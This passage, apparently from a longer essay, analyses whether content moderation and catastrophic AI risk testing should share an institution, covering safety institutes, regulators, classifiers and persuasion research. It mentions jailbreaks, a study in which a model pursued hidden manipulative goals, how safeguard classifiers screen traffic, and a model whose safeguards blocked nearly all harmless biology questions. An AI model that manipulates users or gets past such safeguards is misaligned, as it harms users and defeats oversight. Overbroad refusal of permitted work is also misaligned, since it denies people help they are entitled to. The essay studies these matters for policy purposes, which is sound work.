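# Should content moderation and catastrophic risk evaluation sit in the same institution?

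## Content moderation, catastrophic risk evaluation and the bodies that do them

Content moderation means setting and enforcing rules on what users may post online or what an AI system may generate. Catastrophic risk evaluation means testing AI models for abilities or tendencies that could lead to mass casualties, large-scale cyber damage or loss of human control. Governments and AI companies call both "safety", so anyone who founds or reorganises a safety body has to decide whether it should do both. Supporters of combining them point to shared staff and tools, and to harms that both deal with. Opponents expect disputes over speech to draw effort away from the testing or make it a political target.

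Content moderation and catastrophic risk evaluation share the word "safety" partly by accident, because of how governments took up the subject. In November 2023 the countries at the Bletchley summit, an intergovernmental meeting on AI in Britain, signed a declaration about "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reproduces the key passage, in which the signatories name cybersecurity and biotechnology as their special concerns and add disinformation in the same sentence. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave Britain's new AI Safety Institute a similarly broad remit, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", in words The Independent later quoted. By February 2025 ministers had renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its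 focus. The technology secretary's letter to a select committee, UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and excludes bias and freedom of speech. Content moderators routinely handle fraud and child abuse material, so even the narrower list includes problems from both fields.

### A working week in each job

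An officer at Singapore's Online Safety Commission, which opened in June 2026, does a fairly pure form of content moderation. The commission works under the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025 (AsiaOne, 2026, *Victims of online harms can turn to Online Safety Commission for help*), and its procedure is simple. Zachariah (2026), in *500+ reports in 2 months*, puts its early caseload at more than 500 reports in two months, or roughly sixty a week. Suppose one report comes from a woman whose former partner has posted an intimate picture of her in an online group.

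She can go straight to the commission, whereas a victim of harassment or cyberstalking would have to complain to the platform first. The officer checks whether there are grounds to believe that online harm has occurred. If there are, the commission can order the former partner, the group's administrator or the platform to remove the picture, disable access to it or restrict the account (Xinhua, *Singapore launches online safety commission to tackle digital abuse*, 2026). Ignoring the order is a crime. If the administrator or the platform still does nothing, the commission can direct internet providers to block the site and app stores to stop distributing the app.

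Inside an AI company, the equivalent staff are the trust and safety team, who write the usage rules, detect violations and act against accounts. The team is responsible for many more decisions than a public commission is, and software makes most of them. Safeguard classifiers, which are models that screen prompts or answers, block those that break a rule. The content being moderated is often an answer that no user has yet seen.

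Catastrophic risk evaluators start from a scenario they fear rather than from a complaint. For example, to test whether a new model would help someone with little training produce a dangerous virus, they first write down who the person is, what equipment they have and where untrained people usually fail. Virologists write questions about those points of failure. The team puts the questions to the model, often with its safeguards switched off to show its underlying ability, and compares the answers with those of specialists and with what a novice could find through a search engine. Uplift is the difference between what the novice can do alone and what they can do with the model. If the uplift is large, the evaluators report a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause severe harm if someone used it. Someone else usually decides what to do about the finding.

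Evaluators tend to keep the contents of biological tests private, but more is public about DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre and released in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, which experts selected and PhD-level reviewers checked. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. Accuracy was generally around 50%, and the best models reached about 67%. These scores measure knowledge and don't establish what a novice could do at a laboratory bench.

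Scale also looked at whether the models should have answered at all. They often identified a question as dual-use, meaning that it could serve good or harmful ends, and answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, had expected models to refuse more as risk rose and benefit fell, but found no such relationship. A trust and safety team would recognise the refusal results as its own subject, because they concern what a model may say. They came from the same 600 questions as the accuracy score, which measures what a model can do.

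### Six differences between the jobs

Many of the other differences between the two jobs stem from how often the harm occurs. Moderators deal with harm that has already happened, many times a week, so they can count it. Nobody has publicly traced a mass-casualty attack to help from an AI model, so evaluators of biological risk have no base rate and must reason from proxies. Cyber risk is now an exception, because evaluators can check their tests against real incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House settled its testing framework only weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies.

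Success is also easier to see in moderation than in catastrophic risk evaluation. The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours from a victim's request to remove an intimate image and its copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, invites victims to report platforms that miss the deadline, in a notice republished as Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). Victims can tell whether the law has worked by checking whether the image is still online after 48 hours. An evaluation team can show its scores and the fixes that a developer made before release, but it can't point to an attack that its tests prevented, so its funders must take that benefit on trust. The visibility of moderation does expose moderators to complaints from people whose posts they remove by mistake.

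Content moderation involves more disagreement about values than catastrophic risk evaluation does, though not in every case. Hardly anyone defends posting intimate pictures without consent. But much of the remaining work, on harassment, misinformation or insults to a religion, depends on what a society should tolerate, and people who agree on every fact still disagree about that. In catastrophic risk evaluation, nearly everyone opposes nerve agents, but evaluators and their critics argue about probabilities and about how much useful chemistry a government or company should give up for a small reduction in risk. The latter is also a value judgement, and it arose in DualChem, where the models' ratings of how serious a dual-use question was differed a good deal from the experts' ratings. Still, such disputes seldom divide voters by party.

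The two jobs require people with different expertise. Moderation needs lawyers, investigators, people who know the slang and politics of a particular country, and managers who can run a large caseload. Evaluation needs machine-learning engineers as well as chemists, biologists and security researchers. Araujo and colleagues cite two early hires to show the kind of person the institutes wanted. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, joined the American institute, and Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, joined the British one.

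Moderators and evaluators need to keep different things secret. Moderators should publish their rules, even where they hide their detection methods and protect victims' names, because people can't obey a speech rule or appeal a decision under it unless they can read it. Evaluators have to hide the test itself. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, which is why Scale withheld the DualChem data. In biology, another reason for secrecy is that the correct answers may themselves be dangerous.

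This is a reason to keep questions and answers secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold procedures and conclusions, which the US government has also been doing. In September 2026, the White House had still not released its voluntary testing framework, a month after completing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The testing centre has stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

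The last difference is how far errors can be undone. A platform can restore a post it wrongly deleted, although the discussion may have moved on by then. It can also delete an intimate image it wrongly left up, but not the copies people have saved. This asymmetry is greater for evaluators. If they raise a false alarm, a company loses some weeks and some revenue. If they miss a dangerous capability in a model that runs on the company's own servers, the company can still withdraw the model or add a classifier. It cannot recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a short time. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open Chinese models, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months before them.

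### Safety institutes and regulators

Governments have mostly given the two jobs to different kinds of body. An online safety regulator is a public authority that enforces law on harmful or illegal online content. It can issue orders and penalise those who disobey them, as the Singaporean commission does. A safety institute is a government technical body that tests frontier models, usually without power to regulate them.

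Araujo and colleagues described the first three institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan, when the oldest were less than a year old. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and none was in charge of AI policy in general. None could fine a company or block a release. Araujo and colleagues count this as an advantage, arguing that a body with coercive powers needs elaborate procedures to keep its decisions fair and transparent, and attracts more political trouble the more money is at stake. Without such powers, an institute can stay small, hire specialists and move at roughly the speed of the industry.

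The argument is plausible, but in 2024 little evidence supported it. The institutes were new, and the only body with both regulatory powers and a testing role, the EU's AI Office, had just opened. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies gave institutes access to their models partly because refusing risked stronger enforcement. This creates a tension in the argument, since the institutes would then depend on a threat of regulation that they cannot carry out themselves. The report also records other analysts' objections that institutes specialise too narrowly, duplicate existing standards bodies and are too close to the companies they test.

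Institutes and regulators do different things when a model produces harmful output. Suppose a trick prompt, known as a jailbreak, gets a model to produce both racist abuse and advice on poisons. An institute can measure how easily the trick works, as the UK institute did in early tests where it counted illegal or toxic content among the harmful outputs. A regulator with jurisdiction decides whether the output breaks the law and what the company must do next. An institute can therefore work on speech without governing it, but only up to a point, because someone has to decide what counts as toxic before an answer can be scored as toxic.

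### Five degrees of "same institution"

People who argue over whether one institution should do both content moderation and catastrophic risk evaluation often have different arrangements in mind. The two jobs can share a ministry, so that one minister answers for both and divides the money between them, even if their staff never meet. They can share a law, so that a parliament that reopens the speech provisions also reopens the testing provisions. They can share an agency, with one head, one budget and one press office, which is what people usually mean by a combined body. They can share a team, in which the same people review posts and test models. They can also share a final decision-maker, a person or board that decides both what a model or user may say and whether a model is safe enough to release.

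None of these implies the others, as Britain in early 2026 shows. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology housed the AI Security Institute. It also shared oversight of Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, with the culture ministry (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). The two jobs were therefore joined at the level of the ministry but separate below it. Ofcom enforced a statute with its own staff, while the institute tested models with different staff and no regulatory powers. They also had no final decision-maker in common, since Ofcom ruled on whether platforms complied with the law, and AI companies decided for themselves whether to release the models that the institute had tested.

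The ministerial link between the institute and online safety ended in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigns the institute to the Cabinet Office and online safety to an enlarged culture ministry.

### Who does which job at the end of 2026

Some entries for testing are less firm than those for moderation. In the United States, companies submit to testing voluntarily. Chinese authorities are building a safety benchmark for AI models, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions concerns about data leaks and hallucinations, which are far from catastrophic. National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a standards document written under the guidance of China's internet regulator, does cover loss of control, along with the risks of everyday applications. In Singapore,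 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued a testing guide for AI agents in October and began to accredit testing firms. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), the IMDA is concerned about agents that access sensitive information without permission or take unintended actions, problems that are related to loss of control but milder.

| | Content moderation | Catastrophic risk evaluation |
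|---|---|---|
| UK | Ofcom, under the Online Safety Act | AI Security Institute, in the Cabinet Office |
| US | No general regulator; the FTC enforces removal of intimate images | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the Commerce Department |
| EU | European Commission and national regulators, under the Digital Services Act | The Commission's AI Office, under the AI Act |
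| China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Several bodies, including a standards committee that the Administration guides |
| Singapore | Online Safety Commission, alongside IMDA | Digital Trust Centre, the designated safety institute, alongside IMDA |
| Typical AI company | Trust and safety team | A research team that tests models before release |

Companies are the exception because both jobs usually come under the chief executive, who can overrule the trust and safety team on a usage rule and the evaluators on a release date. In a government, the two jobs can run for years without a common superior below the cabinet.

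## Risks that belong to both jobs

Most harms clearly belong to either content moderation or catastrophic risk evaluation. Moderators can judge harassment without knowing virology, and a model that copies itself off its developer's servers breaks no rule about speech. The distance between the two jobs in government matters mainly because four kinds of case involve both: instructions for biological weapons, sexual images of children, users who describe an attack they are planning, and persuasion on the scale of an election.

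### Instructions for biological weapons

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the cells in a virus culture keep dying. A moderator judges whether the question breaks the company's rule against helping with biological weapons. If it does, the safeguard classifier should block the answer, and a reviewer may close the account if the user keeps trying. An evaluator measures the model's uplift for novices in general.

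Moderators working alone would struggle to set the rule correctly, because the most alarming text isn't always the most useful to an attacker. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, sorts models into three tiers of biological and chemical risk. OpenAI puts step-by-step guidance with specific parameters in the lowest tier, among abilities that add little to what people can already find. A model reaches the middle tier when it gives a novice something close to a conversation with a specialist, including advice that fixes a failed experiment. A moderator with no laboratory experience would probably worry more about the step-by-step guidance than about the troubleshooting.

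Evaluators working alone would know what the model can do but couldn't stop anyone from using it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, connects the two jobs. If evaluators find that a model gives novices meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model.

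Information also travels from moderators to evaluators under Google's equivalent policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google lists account moderation among its possible safeguards. When it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider how often people have attempted the misuse, and the staff who review accounts are the ones likely to know. Moderators and evaluators therefore need a reliable way to share information about biological risk, but this case doesn't require them to have the same manager.

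### Sexual images of children

Preventing AI-generated images of child abuse requires both moderation and evaluation, though few people would call such images a catastrophic risk. Moderators handle them by blocking prompts, removing images, closing accounts and reporting offenders, but they learn of a weakness in a model after somebody has used it to make an image. Finding the weakness before release requires the methods of evaluators, who attack the model and record how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. This testing matters most for open-weight image models, because people can run them without a moderator checking their prompts or images.

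In the UK, making or possessing an indecent image of a child is a crime, even for a developer testing its own product. Developers have therefore had to test indirectly, because a successful direct test would produce an illegal image. They can check, for example, whether a model will produce adult nudity and whether it will depict children in ordinary scenes, and then guess whether it would combine the two.

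In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether a model will generate abuse material. The proposal also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. It would permit testing but not require it, so a developer could choose not to find out what its model generates. Even after the law passed, no one could start testing under it until ministers had chosen the testers.

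Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation moderate content by finding abuse images online and getting them removed, and the scheme would let them do an evaluator's work as well. They already have secure systems and psychological support for staff who handle such images, which a team of chemists and security researchers would have to build from scratch. Even so, a test before release can't replace daily moderation, because users keep finding new tricks after testing ends.

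### A user who describes a planned attack

A user might spend several weeks telling a chatbot about his anger at his former school and then ask how many exits the building has. A moderator reads the conversation, judges whether he intends violence, closes the account and decides whether to call the police. An evaluator can measure how the model behaves with people like him, though not what this man intends. They can test whether the model keeps refusing over a long conversation, whether it encourages someone who talks about violence, and how many staged threats the company's detection system misses.

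A catastrophic risk team might never look at the case, because most school shootings would fall below both of the harm thresholds OpenAI uses. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. For its legal duties, it uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

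Moderators acting alone would see the threat but might misjudge whether it could work. This is a minor problem when the threat involves a gun but a serious one when it involves a pathogen, because they may need a specialist to tell a fantasy from a feasible plan. They also have hours rather than months, and the company can't easily share the evidence, a private conversation, with an outside body. Of the four cases, this one gives the best reason for having people from both jobs who can reach each other quickly. The specialist could work in another department, provided that moderators know whom to call and have permission to share what they have read.

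### Who counts persuasion as a catastrophic risk

Hardly anyone disputes that evaluators should test whether a model can help with biological weapons. But the leading companies disagree about whether persuasion is a job for evaluators or moderators. Moderators forbid certain uses, such as impersonating a candidate, and look for networks of fake accounts. Evaluators measure how much a conversation with the model changes what people believe or do.

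The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, included persuasion as one of four tracked risk categories. Its most dangerous level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. The April 2025 version tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Persuasion is also absent from its second list, which covers capabilities that need more research before OpenAI can track them. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. These are all content moderation, so the company in effect moved persuasion from catastrophic risk evaluation to content moderation.

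The framework's criteria help explain the move. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it is measurable and could plausibly cause severe harm, the threat is new, and the damage would be either immediate or irreparable. Persuasion fits several of these criteria poorly. Governments and parties ran propaganda campaigns long before chatbots existed. A campaign usually takes weeks to work, and opponents can answer it. The harm from a stolen election is also hard to measure in deaths or dollars, however much it damages a country.

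Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal, including Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher who thought OpenAI was shifting its approach. There is a good argument for their objection. Society may have to provide most of the defence against persuasive AI, but it can prepare better if somebody measures how persuasive the models are.

Google did the opposite five months later. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, Google's term for an ability that could lead to severe harm unless the company adds protections. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe harm could reasonably result. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, keeps the level but still labels it exploratory.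 That version also introduced lower warning levels for less extreme risks, but only for weapons and for AI research and misalignment, so manipulation has no lower warning level.

Google accepts much of the case for treating persuasion differently. It argues that the harm would come more slowly than in other scenarios and that society could defend itself, and concludes that it needn't adopt very costly security for such a model. Under OpenAI's criteria, slow and repairable harm is a reason to leave a capability off the list. The two companies may therefore agree about persuasion and disagree mainly about the purpose of a list of catastrophic risks.

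Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate assessment of harmful manipulation, alongside those for weapons and cybersecurity, which includes tests by outsiders. Its section on misuse safeguards has separate headings for cyber and for chemical and biological harm, but none for manipulation. Google evaluates manipulation in much the same way as the other two risks, but the defences it describes in most detail are for those two.

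The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes the same approach to classification as Google. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists four systemic risks that signatories must assess: weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The last covers strategic manipulation aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions. The same four risks appear in a sample company policy that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based mainly on the code's third draft, so the list was stable before the final text.

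OpenAI has consequently had to put persuasion back in its evaluators' document. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the code, lists harmful manipulation and defines it to include influence operations and election interference. But OpenAI sets tiers only for the other three risks and calls its approach to this one exploratory. It argues that monitoring a model after release may be a better way to deal with such risks than evaluating it beforehand. Moderators still do most of the work on persuasion.

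All of these texts are likely to change. OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the *Preparedness Framework*, but the changes it described there concern monitoring, alignment and security, and it didn't mention persuasion.

OpenAI has a point about influence operations, because an investigator who sees the accounts can discover that 300 of them belong to the same foreign agency, which a laboratory test can't reveal. But monitoring can miss the persuasion itself, since a voter persuaded by a chatbot doesn't file a complaint and may not know that anything happened. If the next model were twice as persuasive as the last, moderators might see the same number of suspicious accounts, and only an experiment would show the change.

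### What an experiment on persuasion measures

The most relevant recent experiment comes from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies of conversations with Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, finance or health. The studies had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

Each participant first rated a belief from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with the model for at least five exchanges, while a control group read information cards. The cards were as one-sided as the model, so the comparison shows what conversation added to one-sided facts. Participants then rated the belief again. To see whether the change extended beyond stated views, the researchers asked them to commit to an action in principle and then to commit money.

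The model had a hidden goal in every conversation, but its instructions varied. In one condition, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone. This let them distinguish how often a model tries to manipulate people from how much it changes their minds, which people often conflate.

The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, and it was most manipulative when told to be. Results differed by country and topic. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the model was least effective on health, where the researchers tracked which dietary supplements people preferred. Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how well the manipulation worked.

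This is the most important finding for deciding how to divide the two jobs. A moderator can count the threats, flattery and false claims in the text of a conversation. If that count doesn't predict how much the model influences people, a company that filters out those tactics may still have a highly persuasive model. Akbulut and colleagues also cite large experiments by Hackenburg and others, in which the amount of factual detail in the answers did more to persuade people than personalisation or the size of the model. Most moderation rules would, and usually should, allow a conversation full of facts.

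Several limits affect how much weight an evaluator can give the experiment. Ethics rules prevent researchers from doing participants real harm, so they measured small shifts on relatively safe choices and treated these as a sign of larger danger. Their measure of success records only that someone changed their mind, so it doesn't separate manipulation from honest persuasion. King warns that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Nobody has shown how many points on a 100-point scale would add up to a catastrophe, or to a changed election result. Google names damage to democracy as a possible harm in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, but setting a threshold for that harm is much harder.

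A study of ability can leave out failures that other tests find, as outside research on the same model shows. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would argue for things such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request without a jailbreak. According to King's article, Google tests terrorism and child safety separately from its manipulation study, so this failure was in an area that the study had left to other work.

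A company's list of risks can be a poor guide to how its models behave. The company that had dropped persuasion from its framework had models that refused, while the company that had added it had one that didn't. Both results are from early 2026, and newer models may behave differently. The results show that measuring a model's power to persuade and deciding what the model may argue for are separate tasks, and that a company can do one well while neglecting the other.

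### What "AI safety" includes

Because the same harms often turn up in both jobs, some people conclude that dividing them is a mistake. The most careful version of this argument is in *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025). The paper argues that a research project belongs to the field of AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By that definition, research on bias, misinformation and privacy is as much a part of the field as research on bioterrorism or loss of control.

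On one view, a good definition of the field should explain what its projects have in common and help reduce harm. Large and small harms often have the same origin. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. Some catastrophes are also larger versions of familiar problems, as when misinformation grows until it disables a democracy. A definition restricted to catastrophe would therefore separate closely related problems.

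On the second, they compare a research community that ranks projects by how much harm they would prevent with one that considers only catastrophic harm. The restricted community will reject some useful projects without considering their merits. They answer the objection that a broad field would neglect catastrophe by saying that work on catastrophe would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it wouldn't. They conclude that researchers on both kinds of harm should publish in the same places and advise governments together, and that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

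The argument about common origins is persuasive, and the four cases mostly support it. The argument about priorities is weaker, because the broad community in the comparison is assumed to rank its projects correctly. Few people would object to an institution that always spent its money where it prevented the most harm, but whether a real institution with a broad remit would do so is an empirical question.

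Some people who worry mainly about catastrophe want a narrower definition of "safety." A chatbot may cite safety both when it refuses to write an erotic story and when it refuses to explain how to culture a deadly pathogen. These critics object that the first refusal mostly protects the company's brand. If both count as safety, a company can present its efforts to avoid embarrassment as efforts to prevent mass death. Users and employees who find the prudishness silly may then stop taking other safety measures seriously.

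Harding and Kirk-Giannini have nearly the opposite fear, that a company could talk about distant catastrophes to appear responsible while it resists effective regulation. Both complaints are reasonable, and companies can address both without settling who gets to define "safety". They can report which harm each safeguard addresses and how well it works. Readers could then see how much of the "safety" budget is spent on restricting erotica and how much on reducing the risk from pathogens.

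The critics' complaint also fits the vocabulary better than the staff. The people who write a company's rules on sexual content are often not the people who study catastrophic risk, even where both groups rely on the same training methods. Moderating trivial content can help evaluators, because far more people try to get erotica out of a chatbot than instructions for nerve agents. Where the same safeguard covers both, its failures on erotica give an early and fairly harmless warning.

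Even if Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right that content moderation and catastrophic risk evaluation belong to a single field, it doesn't follow that they belong in one institution. People in the same field can read and use one another's work without sharing an institution's head, budget and powers. The case for a single institution also requires that the two groups can't learn enough from each other unless they answer to the same person. That may be true of a particular company or government, but it needs separate evidence.

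People who work for different institutions can agree on an agenda that covers both kinds of risk. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities for AI safety from an April 2025 meeting in Singapore of more than 100 people from 11 countries. The priorities cover AI's effects on misinformation, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities and loss of control. The contributors worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities in China and the US, the British institute and the EU's AI Office, among others. However, agreeing on research topics is far easier than handling an urgent threat outside office hours.

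Giving the two jobs different names would not separate them either. Even if the critics persuaded every company to stop calling its rules on erotica "safety", the same vice-president could still run both teams.

Even the broad definition leaves out part of content moderation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude questions of power and legitimacy from AI safety because these are not naturally questions about reducing harm. They add that safety researchers generally assume an outcome is harmful and study how to prevent it. Moderators often can't assume this, because people disagree about whether some content, such as insults to a religion, does any harm.

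## Staff expertise and shared tools

Two activities have economies of scope when one organisation can do both for less than two organisations would spend on doing one each. If C is cost, M is content moderation and E is catastrophic risk evaluation, the condition is C(M and E) < C(M) + C(E). An airline that carries freight in the hold of its passenger planes benefits in this way. The economic argument for a combined body applies the same idea to safety work:

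1. Moderation and evaluation need many of the same skills, data or tools.
2. Sharing them is cheaper, or works better, inside one body than between two.
3. The gain from sharing them inside one body exceeds the cost of mixing the jobs.

If all three premises are true, one body should do both jobs, other things being equal. But two separate bodies can also lend each other staff and share software, so a merger's benefit is only what it would add beyond such sharing.

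### How a safeguard classifier works

Safeguard classifiers are the best evidence that the two jobs share tools. Moderators use them against everyday rule-breaking, and evaluators' findings determine which subjects need the strictest classifiers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has explained in some detail how it builds classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

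Staff begin with a constitution, Anthropic's term for a written rule that lists in ordinary language what the model may and may not help with. In one example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which the chemical weapons treaty restricts most tightly. The policy writers need specialists to tell them which harmless-looking questions are dangerous, as they would for any rule on biological weapons.

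A language model then writes large numbers of invented conversations, some allowed and some prohibited, and engineers train the classifier on them. Weapons classifiers depend on synthetic examples because real ones are rare, while moderators of ordinary content have more real violations than they can read. The two jobs therefore share a training method here but not much data.

Once in service, the classifier screens prompts and answers. Anthropic's first version used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The version it described in January 2026 has two stages. A probe, which is a calculation on the model's internal activity as it writes, checks all traffic using little compute. If an exchange looks suspicious, a larger classifier reads the question and answer together and decides whether to block. The probe can be wrong fairly often because it never blocks an exchange itself.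 In an intermediate design that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

Finally, someone has to choose the threshold, which is the score at which the classifier blocks an exchange. With a lower threshold, the classifier misses less harm but refuses more innocent people. For several of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They decided how many refusals they could tolerate and then measured how much protection the classifier gave at that level.

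Classifier technology has improved quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that its classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. By January 2026, the refusal rate on harmless queries was 0.05% and the extra compute was about 1%.

That 0.05% is still the best figure for how precise such a classifier can be, but Anthropic has since chosen a much less precise approach. Its tests suggested that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company therefore blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions at launch and sent them to a less capable model. The testing firm Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly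 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to detail which harmless uses were exempt, consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology questions then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users would also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic still gave the next model, Fable 5.1, a wider safety margin because it was better at hacking. The company accepted that the classifiers would still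 block some harmless work.

The two jobs therefore share engineering tools. The methods for generating examples, screening traffic and measuring refusals hardly depend on the subject, so a team that has built a classifier for nerve agents could build one for fraud. But the rule and the threshold depend heavily on the subject, and the threshold also depends on how common the harm is.

### Innocent requests blocked for each dangerous one

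If dangerous requests are rare enough, nearly all the requests a classifier blocks will be innocent, even if it blocks only one innocent request in 2,000. Let p be the share of requests that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous requests that the classifier catches, and f the share of innocent requests that it blocks. The number of innocent requests blocked for each dangerous one caught is f(1 − p) / (s × p).

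A mistake at Anthropic gives a rough idea of p. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biology classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had a model read everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from people whose job was to attack the model. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that staff checked those 62 by hand and found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help.

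Sixty-two in 133 million is about one in two million. The comparison is loose, because a transcript can contain many exchanges and contractors aren't typical users. The rate among the public can't be zero. TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026) mentions at least five cases in which suspected rogue actors got past controls on who may use Claude. One dangerous request per million is a reasonable guess.

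The table uses an assumed value of 95% for s, roughly the share of attacks that Anthropic's first classifiers stopped, and the January 2026 figure of 0.05% for f.

| Dangerous requests per million | Caught | Innocent requests blocked | Innocent requests blocked per dangerous one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 500 | about 1,050 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 500 | about 530 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 500 | about 53 |
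| 1,000 | 950 | 500 | about 0.5 |

If one request in a million is dangerous, the classifier blocks about 530 innocent requests for each dangerous one it stops. Catching every dangerous request would only lower that to 500. With the 2025 figure of 0.38%, the ratio would be about 4,000 to one. A classifier as broad as Fable 5's at launch could do worse. If it blocked a hypothetical 1% of harmless exchanges, it would block 10,000 in every million, and an 85% cut would leave 1,500.

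Whether it is acceptable to block 530 harmless requests for each dangerous one depends on the harm being prevented. If each person wrongly blocked loses five minutes, stopping one dangerous request takes about 44 hours of other people's time. That is worthwhile if the request had even a small chance of contributing to a pandemic, but far too much if the classifier was there to stop erotic stories.

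The bottom row is closer to what a moderator faces when enforcing a rule that people break every day. At 1,000 violations per million, the same classifier catches about two offenders for each innocent person it blocks, so the moderator can reasonably treat a flag as evidence against an account. A reviewer who did the same in the biology queue would ban hundreds of students and nurses for each real suspect. Both jobs can use the same software, but the people who act on its flags need to interpret them differently.

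A single tool can handle very different harms by ranking conversations for human review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. It reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look and whether it refused. There is a clear economy of scope, because the same instruction covers many kinds of misuse and adding another takes very few extra resources.

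On Fable 5, the method found 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, which can also be wrong. A 1% false-positive rate means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations, so the priority score matters as much as the detection.

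### Skills that only one job needs

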